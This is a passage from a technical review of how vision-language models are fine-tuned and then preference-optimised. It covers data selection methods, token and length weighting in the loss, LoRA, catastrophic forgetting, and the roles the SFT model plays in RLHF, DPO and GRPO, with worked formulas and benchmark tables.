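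Retraining on versions of the datasets with images resembling test images removed lowered FineVision's average by 1.6 points and the other datasets' averages by 2.7 to 3.7, so test leakage does not explain FineVision's lead. Some of the drop may come from losing useful training images that merely resembled test images.

### Scoring agreement and the need for the image

An agreement filter uses a model such as CLIP to score how well each image matches its text, then keeps the highest-scoring examples. This suits captions better than questions. A good example, such as "What colour is the car?" with the answer "Black", may score poorly because it describes only a small part of the photograph.

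In tests by Dong and colleagues, training on the 15% of LLaVA-1.5's mixture with the highest CLIP scores produced a worse model than training on a random 15%. *DICS* (2026) measures agreement more broadly, using a model to score how consistent the image, instruction and response are with one another. It reports that a model trained on 25% of LLaVA-1.5's mixture, chosen by this score and for variety, performed about as well as one trained on all of it.

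Dong and colleagues scored each example by how much it needs its image, measured as the loss without the image minus the loss with it. They discarded every example with a score of zero or less, sorted the rest into 20 clusters by the content of the question, and kept the highest-scoring examples in each cluster. Selecting within clusters keeps one kind of task from crowding out the others, since some kinds tend to score higher, such as geometry questions compared with questions about text in images.

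Other tests of whether an example needs its image measure slightly different things. *VisualFLIP* (2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question when given the real image and when given noise, and drops the question if they barely differ. This method doesn't require a correct answer, but it can't detect a wrong answer in the data, whereas Dong and colleagues' score can because it depends on the given response.

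Asking a model to grade the examples directly has worked less well. Wiedmann and colleagues had two models rate every turn in FineVision from 1 to 5 on formatting, relevance, dependence on the image, and the match between image and question. Removing low-rated turns generally did not improve the trained model, and the full collection gave the best results. Mathematics had lower ratings on all four scales, so a single threshold would also have changed the mixture.

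### Estimating influence on a target task

A more direct approach estimates how much each example would improve performance on a chosen task. A training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$, where $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of its loss. The loss on a target example $z'$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L(z') \approx -\eta \, \nabla L(z') \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

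If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ also lowers the loss on $z'$. The selection method ICONS uses this kind of estimate for several target tasks and favours examples that help many of them.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the method needs a gradient for every example. *DOSE* (2026) also classes ICONS among the methods that require fine-tuning on the full data first, so ICONS saves computation only in later training runs. *CoIDO* (2025) reduces the computation by training its selection method on a random 20% of the data. Influence methods also favour whatever the target examples test. *OnceSelect* avoids this by using only the image and instruction, but it therefore cannot detect a false response.

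### How much of the score a subset keeps

Dong and colleagues compared these approaches by keeping 15% of LLaVA-1.5's mixture with each one. On each of ten benchmarks, they divided the resulting model's score by the score of a model trained on the full mixture, then averaged the ten ratios.

| Basis of selection | Share of full-data score retained |
|---|---|
| Agreement between image and text (CLIP) | 92.0% |
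| Random choice | 94.2% |
| Influence on target tasks (ICONS) | 97.1% |
| Learned importance and variety (CoIDO) | 97.7% |
| Need for the image, within clusters | 100.2% |

The *CoIDO* method took 23 GPU-hours, including scoring, compared with 76 for training on the full mixture. It averaged 100.2% of the full-data model's performance, but it fell behind that model on six benchmarks while beating it on four, and without its best result the average would be 99.4%. Changing the number of clusters moved the average by up to 1.3 points, about half the method's lead over the next-best one. ICONS did better in its developers' own evaluation, which *CoIDO* cites, than in *CoIDO*'s test. It retained 98.6% of full-data performance with 133,000 examples, or 20% of the data.

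The random subset lost less than 6%, so much of LLaVA-1.5's mixture is redundant for these benchmarks. When Dong and colleagues repeated the test with three models from the newer Qwen2.5-VL family, a random 15% retained about 98% to 99%. They do not give those models' scores before fine-tuning, so it is possible that the models had little left to learn from the mixture.

The percentages also depend on the choice of benchmarks. None of the ten focuses on charts or scanned documents, but several of those in *Does the Question Really Matter?* (2026), another selection study, do. A subset that retains full performance on one set of benchmarks could perform much worse on the other.

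On Vision-Flan, the same filter kept 15% of the data and raised the average score to 115.8% of the full-data score, which suggests much of the collection was hurting performance. But the score on open-ended questions rose only from 35.7 to 39.5. Filtering can't add long conversational answers to a collection that lacks them.

### Difficulty for the model being trained

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, studied the difficulty of training examples, which depends on the model as much as on the example. They had a VLM answer each training question eight times and classed the question as easy if all eight answers were correct, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise.

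Models trained by reinforcement learning often do better than SFT models on data unlike their training data. GRPO effectively skips easy and hard questions, because the sampled answers to each such question all get the same reward, while SFT trains on every question. Lu and colleagues suspected that this difference in data explained much of GRPO's advantage.

To test the idea, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models on the same number of easy, medium or hard examples. One task was to name the object in a photograph from ImageNet. They tested the models on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on artistic versions of objects (ImageNet-R) and on natural photographs that tend to confuse classifiers (ImageNet-A). The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model in percent.

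| Training examples | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond a short warm-up | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Training on hard examples worked as well as training on medium ones for the familiar task, but accuracy on artistic images fell by 14 points. The effect was much weaker on a second task, finding the object that a phrase describes, where hard examples raised or lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unfamiliar data by at most a point.

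Lu and colleagues next compared complete training methods by their average accuracy on four unfamiliar test sets. For the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT on all the data scored 57.6%, GRPO 59.5%, and SFT on medium examples alone 60.4%. SFT on easy and medium examples scored highest, at 61.1%. (The paper reports 62.1%, but its four scores average 61.1%.) On ImageNet itself, SFT on all the data was still the most accurate, at 93.7% compared with 91.4% for SFT on easy and medium examples.

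Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the data. Even a 5% share of hard examples lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.5 on ImageNet-A, compared with leaving them out. They produced larger gradients than other examples throughout training, so each one changed the weights more.

The filter also helped with reasoning. Lu and colleagues trained on a larger model's solutions to school science and mathematics problems, checked for correct answers. Using only medium examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks from 53.9 to 55.3, while GRPO reached 53.1.

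These results are good evidence that the choice of examples explains part of GRPO's advantage, but probably not all of it. In most of the experiments, Lu and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 50.6 on ImageNet-R, compared with 45.0 for SFT on medium examples and 35.0 for ordinary SFT. They tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

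The method also needs answers that a program can check, so it can't sort image descriptions. Its categories are rough. A question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time has a 43% chance of getting eight wrong answers in a row and being classed as hard. A mislabelled photograph will usually be classed as hard too, and the experiments do not show how much of the harm comes from bad labels.

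### Small curated sets or large ones

By contrast, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, found that SFT works best with a small set of examples that are hard for the pretrained model, and that a larger set can dilute what the model learned in pretraining. Their theoretical analysis used a simplified transformer that learns linear regression, with no images or language.

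The theoretical model and the findings of Lu and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. In the model, hard examples represent a skill that pretraining missed and that the final test requires. Lu and colleagues also found that hard examples improved performance on the task they came from, at least in classification, but they found that performance on other kinds of images got worse.

Text-only experiments also support using small, carefully chosen datasets. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter language models on reasoning data. Adding more SFT data of mixed quality did not improve performance on average and reduced mathematics performance by about 5%, while adding only 0.4% more high-quality data helped consistently. Reasoning traces are much longer than most answers about images, so the result may not apply to VLMs.

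The evidence from VLMs is less contradictory than the argument suggests, because the experiments tested different things. Dong and colleagues fixed the collection and tested how little of it would preserve the scores, while Wiedmann and colleagues compared collections over a fixed number of training steps. *DICS* combines the two approaches and reports that a selected quarter of a 6-million-example collection produced a better model than the whole. Collecting widely and then training on a well-chosen part is therefore a reasonable plan, at least for benchmark scores. Neither Dong's team nor Wiedmann's went on to preference training, where the best SFT mixture might differ.

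Wide collection matters most for abilities that older datasets leave out. FineVision includes tasks where a model must find the right place to click on a screen. On one benchmark of this skill, the small model trained on FineVision got 20% right, while two SmolVLM2 models, one four times its size, got none. After all three were trained further on screen tasks, the FineVision model reached 48%, the larger SmolVLM2 model 41% and the smaller one 24%.

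## How the fine-tuning step changes the model

Two developers can fine-tune the same model on the same triples and get different results. They may average the loss differently or update different parts of the model, or one may take larger steps and make more passes through the data. These choices affect which words in the responses change the model most and how much of its earlier ability it keeps.

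### The loss on one short answer

Each response token adds $-\log p$ to the SFT loss, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. The image and the instruction add no terms to the loss and serve only as context for predicting the response. Visual tokens are continuous vectors, so the vocabulary contains no correct entry for the model to predict, and *ACE-Brain-0* (2026) describes leaving them out of the loss as common practice. Instructions consist of ordinary tokens, but training on them would teach the model to write users' questions as well as answer them. The image still affects training because the gradient passes back through the visual tokens to the connector, and to the encoder unless the developer has frozen it.

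Suppose a user asks what colour the car in LLaVA's car-park photograph is, and the response in the training data is "It is black." Before the training step, the model gives the four tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.90 | 0.11 | 5% |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| black | 0.20 | 1.61 | 81% |
| . | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3% |
| Total | | 1.99 | 100% |

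Only "black" depends on the photograph. It supplies 81% of the loss and gets the strongest correction. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient pushes up the score of the given token in proportion to $1 - p$, which is 0.8 for "black" and 0.1 for "It". But a low probability can mean different things, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out. If the response wrongly called the car red, "red" would probably have a low probability too, and the push towards it would be just as strong.

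If "black" instead appears in a fluent description of 100 tokens, and the other 99 each have a probability of 0.9, the total loss is about 12.0 and "black" accounts for 13% of it. Its contribution to the average loss per token falls from 0.40 to 0.016. Training can then reduce the loss a good deal by making the phrasing more predictable, even if the model still gets the colour wrong.

*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) found a similar imbalance in real responses, where a small minority of tokens accounts for most of the dependence on the image. A plain average over all tokens dilutes this minority. To counter this, *Visual-Advantage On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) averages the most image-dependent 20% of tokens separately and gives that group half the total weight, so each token in it counts four times as much as a token outside it. Both papers study later training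 on responses that the model writes itself, but a plain average dilutes the visual words in SFT for the same reason.

However, concentrating the loss on the decisive word can backfire. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter VLM on questions it had answered wrongly, with half the loss coming from these repairs and half from replayed examples. One variant computed the repair loss on the answer token alone, and another gave that token a weight of 8 instead of 2. Their accuracy fell by only 1.8 and 3.5 points when the questions were reworded, but both had lower precision on RePOPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in an image, so a larger share of their "yes" answers was wrong.

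### Weighting long and short answers

A batch contains many responses of different lengths, so the developer also has to decide how much each response counts. If response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, a total loss of $\ell_i$ and a weight of $w_i$ on every token, the loss for the batch is

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i}{\sum_i w_i T_i}$$

The choice of weight matters a great deal in a collection like FineVision, where the average length ranges from 2.5 tokens for VQAv2 answers to 638 for one set of descriptions.

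| Token weight $w_i$ | What it averages over | Weight of a 638-token description relative to a 2.5-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ | Tokens | 255 |
| $1/\sqrt{T_i}$ | A compromise | 16 |
| $1/T_i$ | Examples | 1 |

Developers use all three methods. Qian and colleagues averaged over tokens in LoopVL's SFT. *Ψ-0.6* (2026) reports averaging over tokens in pretraining, then giving every sequence equal weight in instruction training. *InternVL3.5* (2025) uses the square-root compromise, though in pretraining.

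Clark and colleagues combined the square-root rule with fixed weights because Molmo2's data ranges from one-token multiple-choice answers to video captions of more than 4,000 tokens. They gave each token a weight of 0.1 in video captions, 0.2 in pointing answers, and $4/\sqrt{n}$ in most other answers, where $n$ is the answer's length in tokens. A 4,000-token caption then counts 100 times as much as a one-token answer, rather than 4,000 times as much if all tokens had equal weight. In a test on video data, removing the weights lowered the average question-answering score from 64.8 to 64.0 and raised the caption score from 39.5 to 40.0.

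*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) reports a similar comparison from late pretraining, with 100 billion tokens for each version. Square-root weighting raised the average on vision-language benchmarks from 61.81 to 62.54 and left the text average unchanged at 61.90. Nearly all the gain came from locating things in an image. Scores on those tasks rose by 3.93 points, while no other visual category changed by more than 0.25. Weighting therefore seems to shift ability between tasks more than it raises it overall, and a developer who cares most about long descriptions may be better off without it.

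### Which weights change, and by how much

Liu and colleagues froze LLaVA's encoder during SFT, and many developers still do. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026), which fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter VLM as a video assistant, freezes the encoder and trains the rest. *MoLE* (2026) freezes both the encoder and the connector. Freezing the encoder saves memory and preserves what it has already learned from far more images than SFT provides. It may also do little harm to performance. In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026), SFT gave almost the same results with the encoder frozen or trained, although that was not true of every training method in the paper.

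A developer can also restrict how the trained parts change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank $r$ is 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Training only $B$ and $A$ greatly reduces memory use and confines the change in each weight matrix to 16 directions. *WOVEN* (2026), on teaching VLMs to predict how scenes change, applies LoRA to the attention layers. *VIEScore2* (2026), on judging generated images, applies it to all linear layers, then merges the LoRA update into the model and trains every weight with GRPO.

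| Project | What SFT updates | Highest learning rate | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (2023) | Connector and language model, in full | 0.00002 | 3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (2026) | Language and vision parts together | 0.00001 | More than one for reasoning traces |
| *WOVEN* (2026) | Attention layers, rank 16 | 0.0001 | 3 |
| *VIEScore2* (2026) | All linear layers, rank 32 | 0.0002 | 5, with the model from the fourth used for GRPO |

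The learning rate scales each weight update. LoRA runs usually have higher learning rates than full SFT, but the rates are hard to compare because LoRA also scales its update by $\alpha/r$. This factor is 2 in *MoLE* and 0.25 in *WOVEN*, although both have the same rank and learning rate. Full SFT often starts with a learning rate near 0.00002 and then lowers it. *Youtu-VL* (2026), for example, reports a decline from 0.00002 to 0.000002.

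Small adjustments to the learning rate may not matter much. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, the best alternative learning rate and batch size gained 0.39 points, less than the typical spread between runs that differed only in their random seed. A large error is more serious. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) doubled the highest learning rate for multimodal pretraining because the higher rate had done better in small-scale tests. In the full-size run, the loss on text rose slowly, and returning to the original rate slowed the rise but didn't stop it.

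The best number of training passes depends on the data. NVIDIA found that an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, gained little after one pass over reasoning traces from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nemotron 3.5 Super kept improving over several passes through traces from Kimi K3. NVIDIA attributes this to the Kimi traces being more concise and dense, but Super is also smaller than Ultra, so the traces may not be the only reason. More passes can also help on narrow tasks. In *KamonBench* (2026), where models describe the parts of Japanese family crests in code, training for up to 12 passes instead of 3 helped more than moving from a 4-billion- to an 8-billion-parameter model.

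### Changes in the answers and inside the model

A fairly small SFT set can change the form of a model's answers without making them more accurate. In *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models on 11,000 questions with responses in three formats: a direct answer, a description followed by an answer, and a description followed by reasoning and an answer. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model before and after SFT.

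| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics) | 37.9 | 38.9 | 878 | 693 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 84.8 | 82.1 | 45 | 158 |
| MMBench (general questions) | 70.9 | 73.5 | 136 | 389 |
| Average of all seven tested | 54.4 | 54.4 | 474 | 483 |

The model's mathematics answers became shorter, and its answers to simple reading questions became more than three times as long. It had learned the new formats but not when to use each one, so Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach that.

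*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares the internal vectors of a one-billion-parameter text model before and after fine-tuning. Chopra fine-tuned all the model's weights on one task at a time, using at most 2,000 examples. The cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned vectors never fell below 0.96, which suggests little change. Chopra then passed the vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each one down into a few active features that people can often interpret. Measured on these features, similarity after training on logical inference was 0.87 in an early layer but 0.56 in a late one. Features unrelated to the task changed too.

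The autoencoder was built for the original model, so part of the drop may occur because it fits the fine-tuned model's vectors less well. The result also comes from a small model without images. Still, the result makes it less surprising that SFT on one skill can disturb another.

### What imitation leaves out

In the car-park example, "black" had a probability of 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for all other tokens. The loss on "black" is 1.61 whether most of that 0.8 belongs to "white", which is wrong, or to "dark", which would be reasonable. The gradient pushes down each alternative's score in proportion to its probability, whether or not it is correct. SFT therefore provides no information about which wrong answer to avoid or how bad it is. Token weights can't provide it either. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* shows that a weight of zero or more can strengthen or weaken the push towards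 the given token but never reverse it. A preference pair with "It is white" as the rejected response would provide the missing information.

SFT also trains the model to predict each word of a response from the correct words before it, even where the model would have written something else. In use, the model has to continue from its own words. If it describes three people, an SUV and a dog when there is no dog in the image, it has to continue from a sentence unlike those in its training data, and it may go on to describe the dog. Longer responses give it more chances to make a mistake. If a response that was correct so far had a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, 63% of 100-token responses would contain a mistake.

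NVIDIA had a related problem with Nemotron's draft head, a small component that predicts several tokens ahead for the main model to check together. In standard training, the draft head received correct internal states from the main model, but in use it relied increasingly on its own, and its later predictions got worse. NVIDIA mixed the head's own states into its training and changed the loss. The average number of tokens accepted per check rose from 3.79 to 4.61, with the largest gains in the later predictions. NVIDIA made both changes at once, and a draft head isn't a whole VLM, so this is only indirect evidence about SFT. NVIDIA's final distillation stage avoids the mismatch in the main model by training it only on responses it generated itself.

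### Losing text ability and general knowledge

Fine-tuning on images changes the weights that the language model uses for text, and can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. *LinguDistill* (2026) reports that fine-tuning often erodes language ability too, even on tasks without images, and that further fine-tuning does not easily restore it. The paper's remedy is to train the VLM to match the original language model's probabilities on language-heavy data. This brought the average on two text benchmarks, one on science knowledge and one on common sense, back to the original VLM's level, with little effect on visual tasks.

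The more common remedy is to keep text in the mixture, as *Deep Pre-Alignment for VLMs* (2026) notes. Clark and colleagues drew 9.1% of Molmo2's SFT examples from text-only instructions for this purpose. The best measurement of how much training on images reduces text performance comes from *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), which compares models trained from scratch. With the same amount of text, models that also trained on images scored only 0.1 points lower on text benchmarks at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.6 lower at 4 billion. With the same total computation, they trained on about 30% less text and scored 0.5 to 3.9 points lower, so most of the loss came from the missing text. SFT starts from a finished language model, which has more to forget, so the loss could be larger.

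Mixing also works less well when the new task is very different from the old ones. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B's score on POPE, the yes-or-no test for objects, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after fine-tuning only on robot movements. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary visual questions did not prevent the decline.

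Low-rank updates (LoRA) can help protect a model's existing abilities, but the protection may not last through repeated fine-tuning. *Actions as Language* (2025) reports that a VLM trained to control a robot lost little accuracy on visual questions, and credits LoRA with most of this protection. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo (2026) applied LoRA to a 7-billion-parameter model that both answers questions about images and generates them. One fine-tuning run left its general text ability almost unchanged. After three runs in a row, its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 10 to 100 times that of the original model. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth did not prevent this. Constraining whichever output was not being trained, text or images, prevented the damage to untrained abilities without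 reducing what the model learned.

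## How the fine-tuned model sets the terms for preference optimisation

The SFT model can play up to four roles in later training, depending on the method, and each role can pass on a weakness from SFT.

| Role of the SFT model | RLHF | DPO | GRPO on checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless developers skip SFT |
| Source of the compared responses | Yes | Often | At the first step, then its updated versions |
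| Reference model | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |
| Initial reward model | Often | No | No |

Sun and colleagues used SFT models in all four roles when they applied RLHF to LLaVA, so their project is a practical example of several of these routes.

### Starting weights

Later training can correct a weakness in the starting weights only if that weakness affects the reward strongly enough. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, using pictures of Sudoku grids and of graphs that the model had to colour so that no two connected nodes shared a colour. Their models, which had about two billion parameters, first transcribed the picture as text and then reasoned towards an answer, so the researchers could score reading and reasoning separately.

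Ordinary SFT gave the copying little weight. In the graph task, the copying made up 2.2% of the response tokens and, for one model, 1.3% of the loss. For the next stage, Wu and colleagues chose SFT models that read and reasoned about equally well and trained them using GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. Reasoning improved more than reading in all four combinations of model and task. The reward correlated with correct reasoning at 0.65 to 1.00 but with correct reading at only 0.34 to 0.43, because a perfect reading gets no reward if the reasoning then fails.

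After this training, one model read 22.6% of the graphs correctly and solved 18.8%, so most of its failures involved a misread graph. Misreading may account for a smaller share of failures in larger models or on other tasks, because these models were small and copying out a whole graph without error is a stricter test of vision than most questions about photographs.

Freezing the vision encoder ties the optimised model more closely to the fine-tuned one. *Vision-G1* (2025) describes a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-VL that changed only the language model, so training could not recover any detail missing from the visual tokens.

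### The responses that people compare

To collect preferences, Sun and colleagues took 10,000 LLaVA conversations held out from SFT and had the SFT model regenerate the last response in each. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which varies the wording but still favours likely tokens. Crowdworkers then chose between responses.

A comparison gives information about an error only if one response contains it and the other does not. Suppose that 95% of the SFT model's descriptions of a certain photograph mention a dog that isn't there. Only 9.5% of pairs of independent descriptions would differ on the dog, compared with 50% if the model made the mistake half the time. The errors a model makes most consistently are therefore among the slowest to correct by comparing its own responses.

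Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, see shared hallucinations as the main drawback of taking both responses from the model itself. They argue that these increase the amount of data and the number of training rounds needed. A pair in which both responses mention a dog that isn't in the image may even do harm, since an annotator still has to choose one, perhaps for its clearer prose, and training can then make a description with a dog more likely.

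Faults in the SFT data can also enter preference optimisation through the prompts. For reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues used only the first question of each LLaVA conversation, so that the model would not have to continue from details GPT-4 had invented.

### The reward model

Sun and colleagues' reward model sometimes missed hallucinations. They made it by adding to an SFT model a layer that turns the model's last internal vector into a single score. A reward model has to detect that the photograph contains no dog in order to give "a dog waits beside them" a low score. A VLM that described a dog that wasn't there may well have lacked that ability, so a reward model made from it is likely to miss some of the same errors.

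"Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF" describes two attempts to keep the reward model from sharing the visual errors of the VLM it scores. First, the reward model for both the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter VLMs was built from a 13-billion-parameter SFT model that took higher-resolution images. Second, during both training and scoring, the reward model received facts that the VLM in training did not, such as five human-written captions of a photograph. Captions help expose large errors, since a response about a dog is suspicious if none of the five mentions one, but they rarely settle details such as the colour of a strap or the number of bags in a corner.

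RLHF also tended to make responses longer, which in VLMs brought more hallucinations, so Sun and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

The reference model's influence can be worked out exactly. For an image and request $x$, RLHF looks for the response probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

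where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the reference model's probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from them. Rafailov and colleagues derive the solution in a few steps:

1. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. The whole objective is therefore the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
2. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. The quantity to minimise is the average of $\log\left[\pi / (\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta})\right]$.
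3. The term $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ is not a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one. Call the result $\pi^*$.
4. The objective is now $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same.

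The best possible model is therefore

$$\pi^* = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Each response's new probability is its probability under the SFT reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward and rescaled by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose only two responses are possible, and the good one's reward is 1 higher than the bad one's. The table shows how likely the good response becomes at the optimum.

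| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Reference probability 0.001 | Reference probability 0.000000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | Under 0.000001% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 0.002% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | Over 99.99% | 33% |

The KL penalty for always giving the good response explains the pattern. If the reference model gives that response with probability $p$, the penalty is $\beta \ln(1/p)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a probability of 0.001 gives a penalty of 0.69, which is less than the reward of 1 that the change would gain. For a probability of one in a billion, the penalty is 2.07, which is more than the reward gained, so the optimum stays close to the reference.

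In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of human preferences, a person prefers the first of two responses with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A reward gap of 1 therefore means that people prefer the better response 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, this moderate preference is enough to turn a response that the SFT model gave once in a thousand attempts into the optimised model's usual answer.

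Preference optimisation amplifies errors in the reward in the same way. If a hallucinated response should have tied with an accurate one but the reward model scores it 1 higher, its probability also rises from 0.1% to 96%. A large $\beta$ protects against errors in the reward model but preserves errors in the SFT model, and a small one does the reverse. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes this as a choice between a model that barely moves and one that can over-optimise.

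The tiny probability in the last column is normal for any exact wording of a long description. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about two in ten billion. The combined probability of all the responses that get the matter right is therefore more important than the probability of any one of them. If they all have the same reward, the formula applies to their total probability. An SFT model that calls the car black in thousands of different phrasings is a good starting point, even though each phrasing is unlikely.

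### The DPO loss and its fading update

DPO reaches the same optimum, at least in theory, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for $\pi^*$ to express the reward through the probabilities:

$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels, which is fortunate because nobody can sum over every possible response. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training. With the prompt $x$ left out for brevity, the margin is

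$$m = \beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]$$

and the loss for the pair and its gradient are

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m) \left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\right]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so the bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales both changes. When the model in training starts as a copy of the reference, $m$ is 0 and the factor is 0.5. It falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and to 0.018 at a margin of 4. A pair with a large margin therefore has almost no further effect, and training concentrates on the others. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

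The margin measures change since SFT, not the model's current ranking of the two responses. Every pair starts with the same factor of 0.5, however strongly the SFT model favoured either response. Suppose the SFT model makes the rejected response 100 million times as likely as the preferred one. At $\beta = 0.5$, the margin reaches 4 when training has reduced that ratio by a factor of about 3,000. The update has then nearly vanished, but the rejected response is still more than 30,000 times as likely. Yang and colleagues go further and claim that DPO can never learn a preferred response this far from the reference.

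A growing margin between the preferred and rejected responses does not guarantee that the preferred one becomes more likely, because the DPO loss also falls if both probabilities drop and the rejected one drops faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed severe cases of this in text models with one-word answers. In one experiment, they ran SFT on the preferred words, then used DPO to train a one-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never". During DPO training, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

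"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" traces the fall in the preferred response's probability to the model's internal vectors. If the preferred and rejected responses have similar vectors, training the model away from the rejected one also makes the preferred one less likely, and the lost probability shifts to other responses. Whether a pair is safe to train on therefore depends on the model as well as the words. In one experiment, DPO on pairs that favoured refusing unsafe requests cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar vectors largely prevented this drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

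When preference pairs come from an unknown source, SFT can bring the reference model closer to them. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model that matched a public set of dialogue preferences, so they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the preferred responses alone and used the result as both the reference and the starting point for DPO. With a fixed set of pairs, DPO can still learn only from the responses already collected.

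### Groups that teach nothing in GRPO

GRPO gets around this last restriction by sampling new responses throughout training, but it can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced one. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and GRPO samples $g$ independent responses, the chance that all of them get the same score is

$$(1-p)^g + p^g$$

as Aphale and Liu (2026) set out in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. The remaining groups are mixed, with at least one right answer and one wrong one.

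| Success rate on the question | Mixed groups, 4 samples | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 30% | 75.2% | 94.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 96.6% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 27.5% |

When all responses in a group have the same score, GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes the standard solution of giving every response in the group a weight of zero. The group can still pull the model back towards the reference model if the loss includes a KL penalty, as standard GRPO does according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

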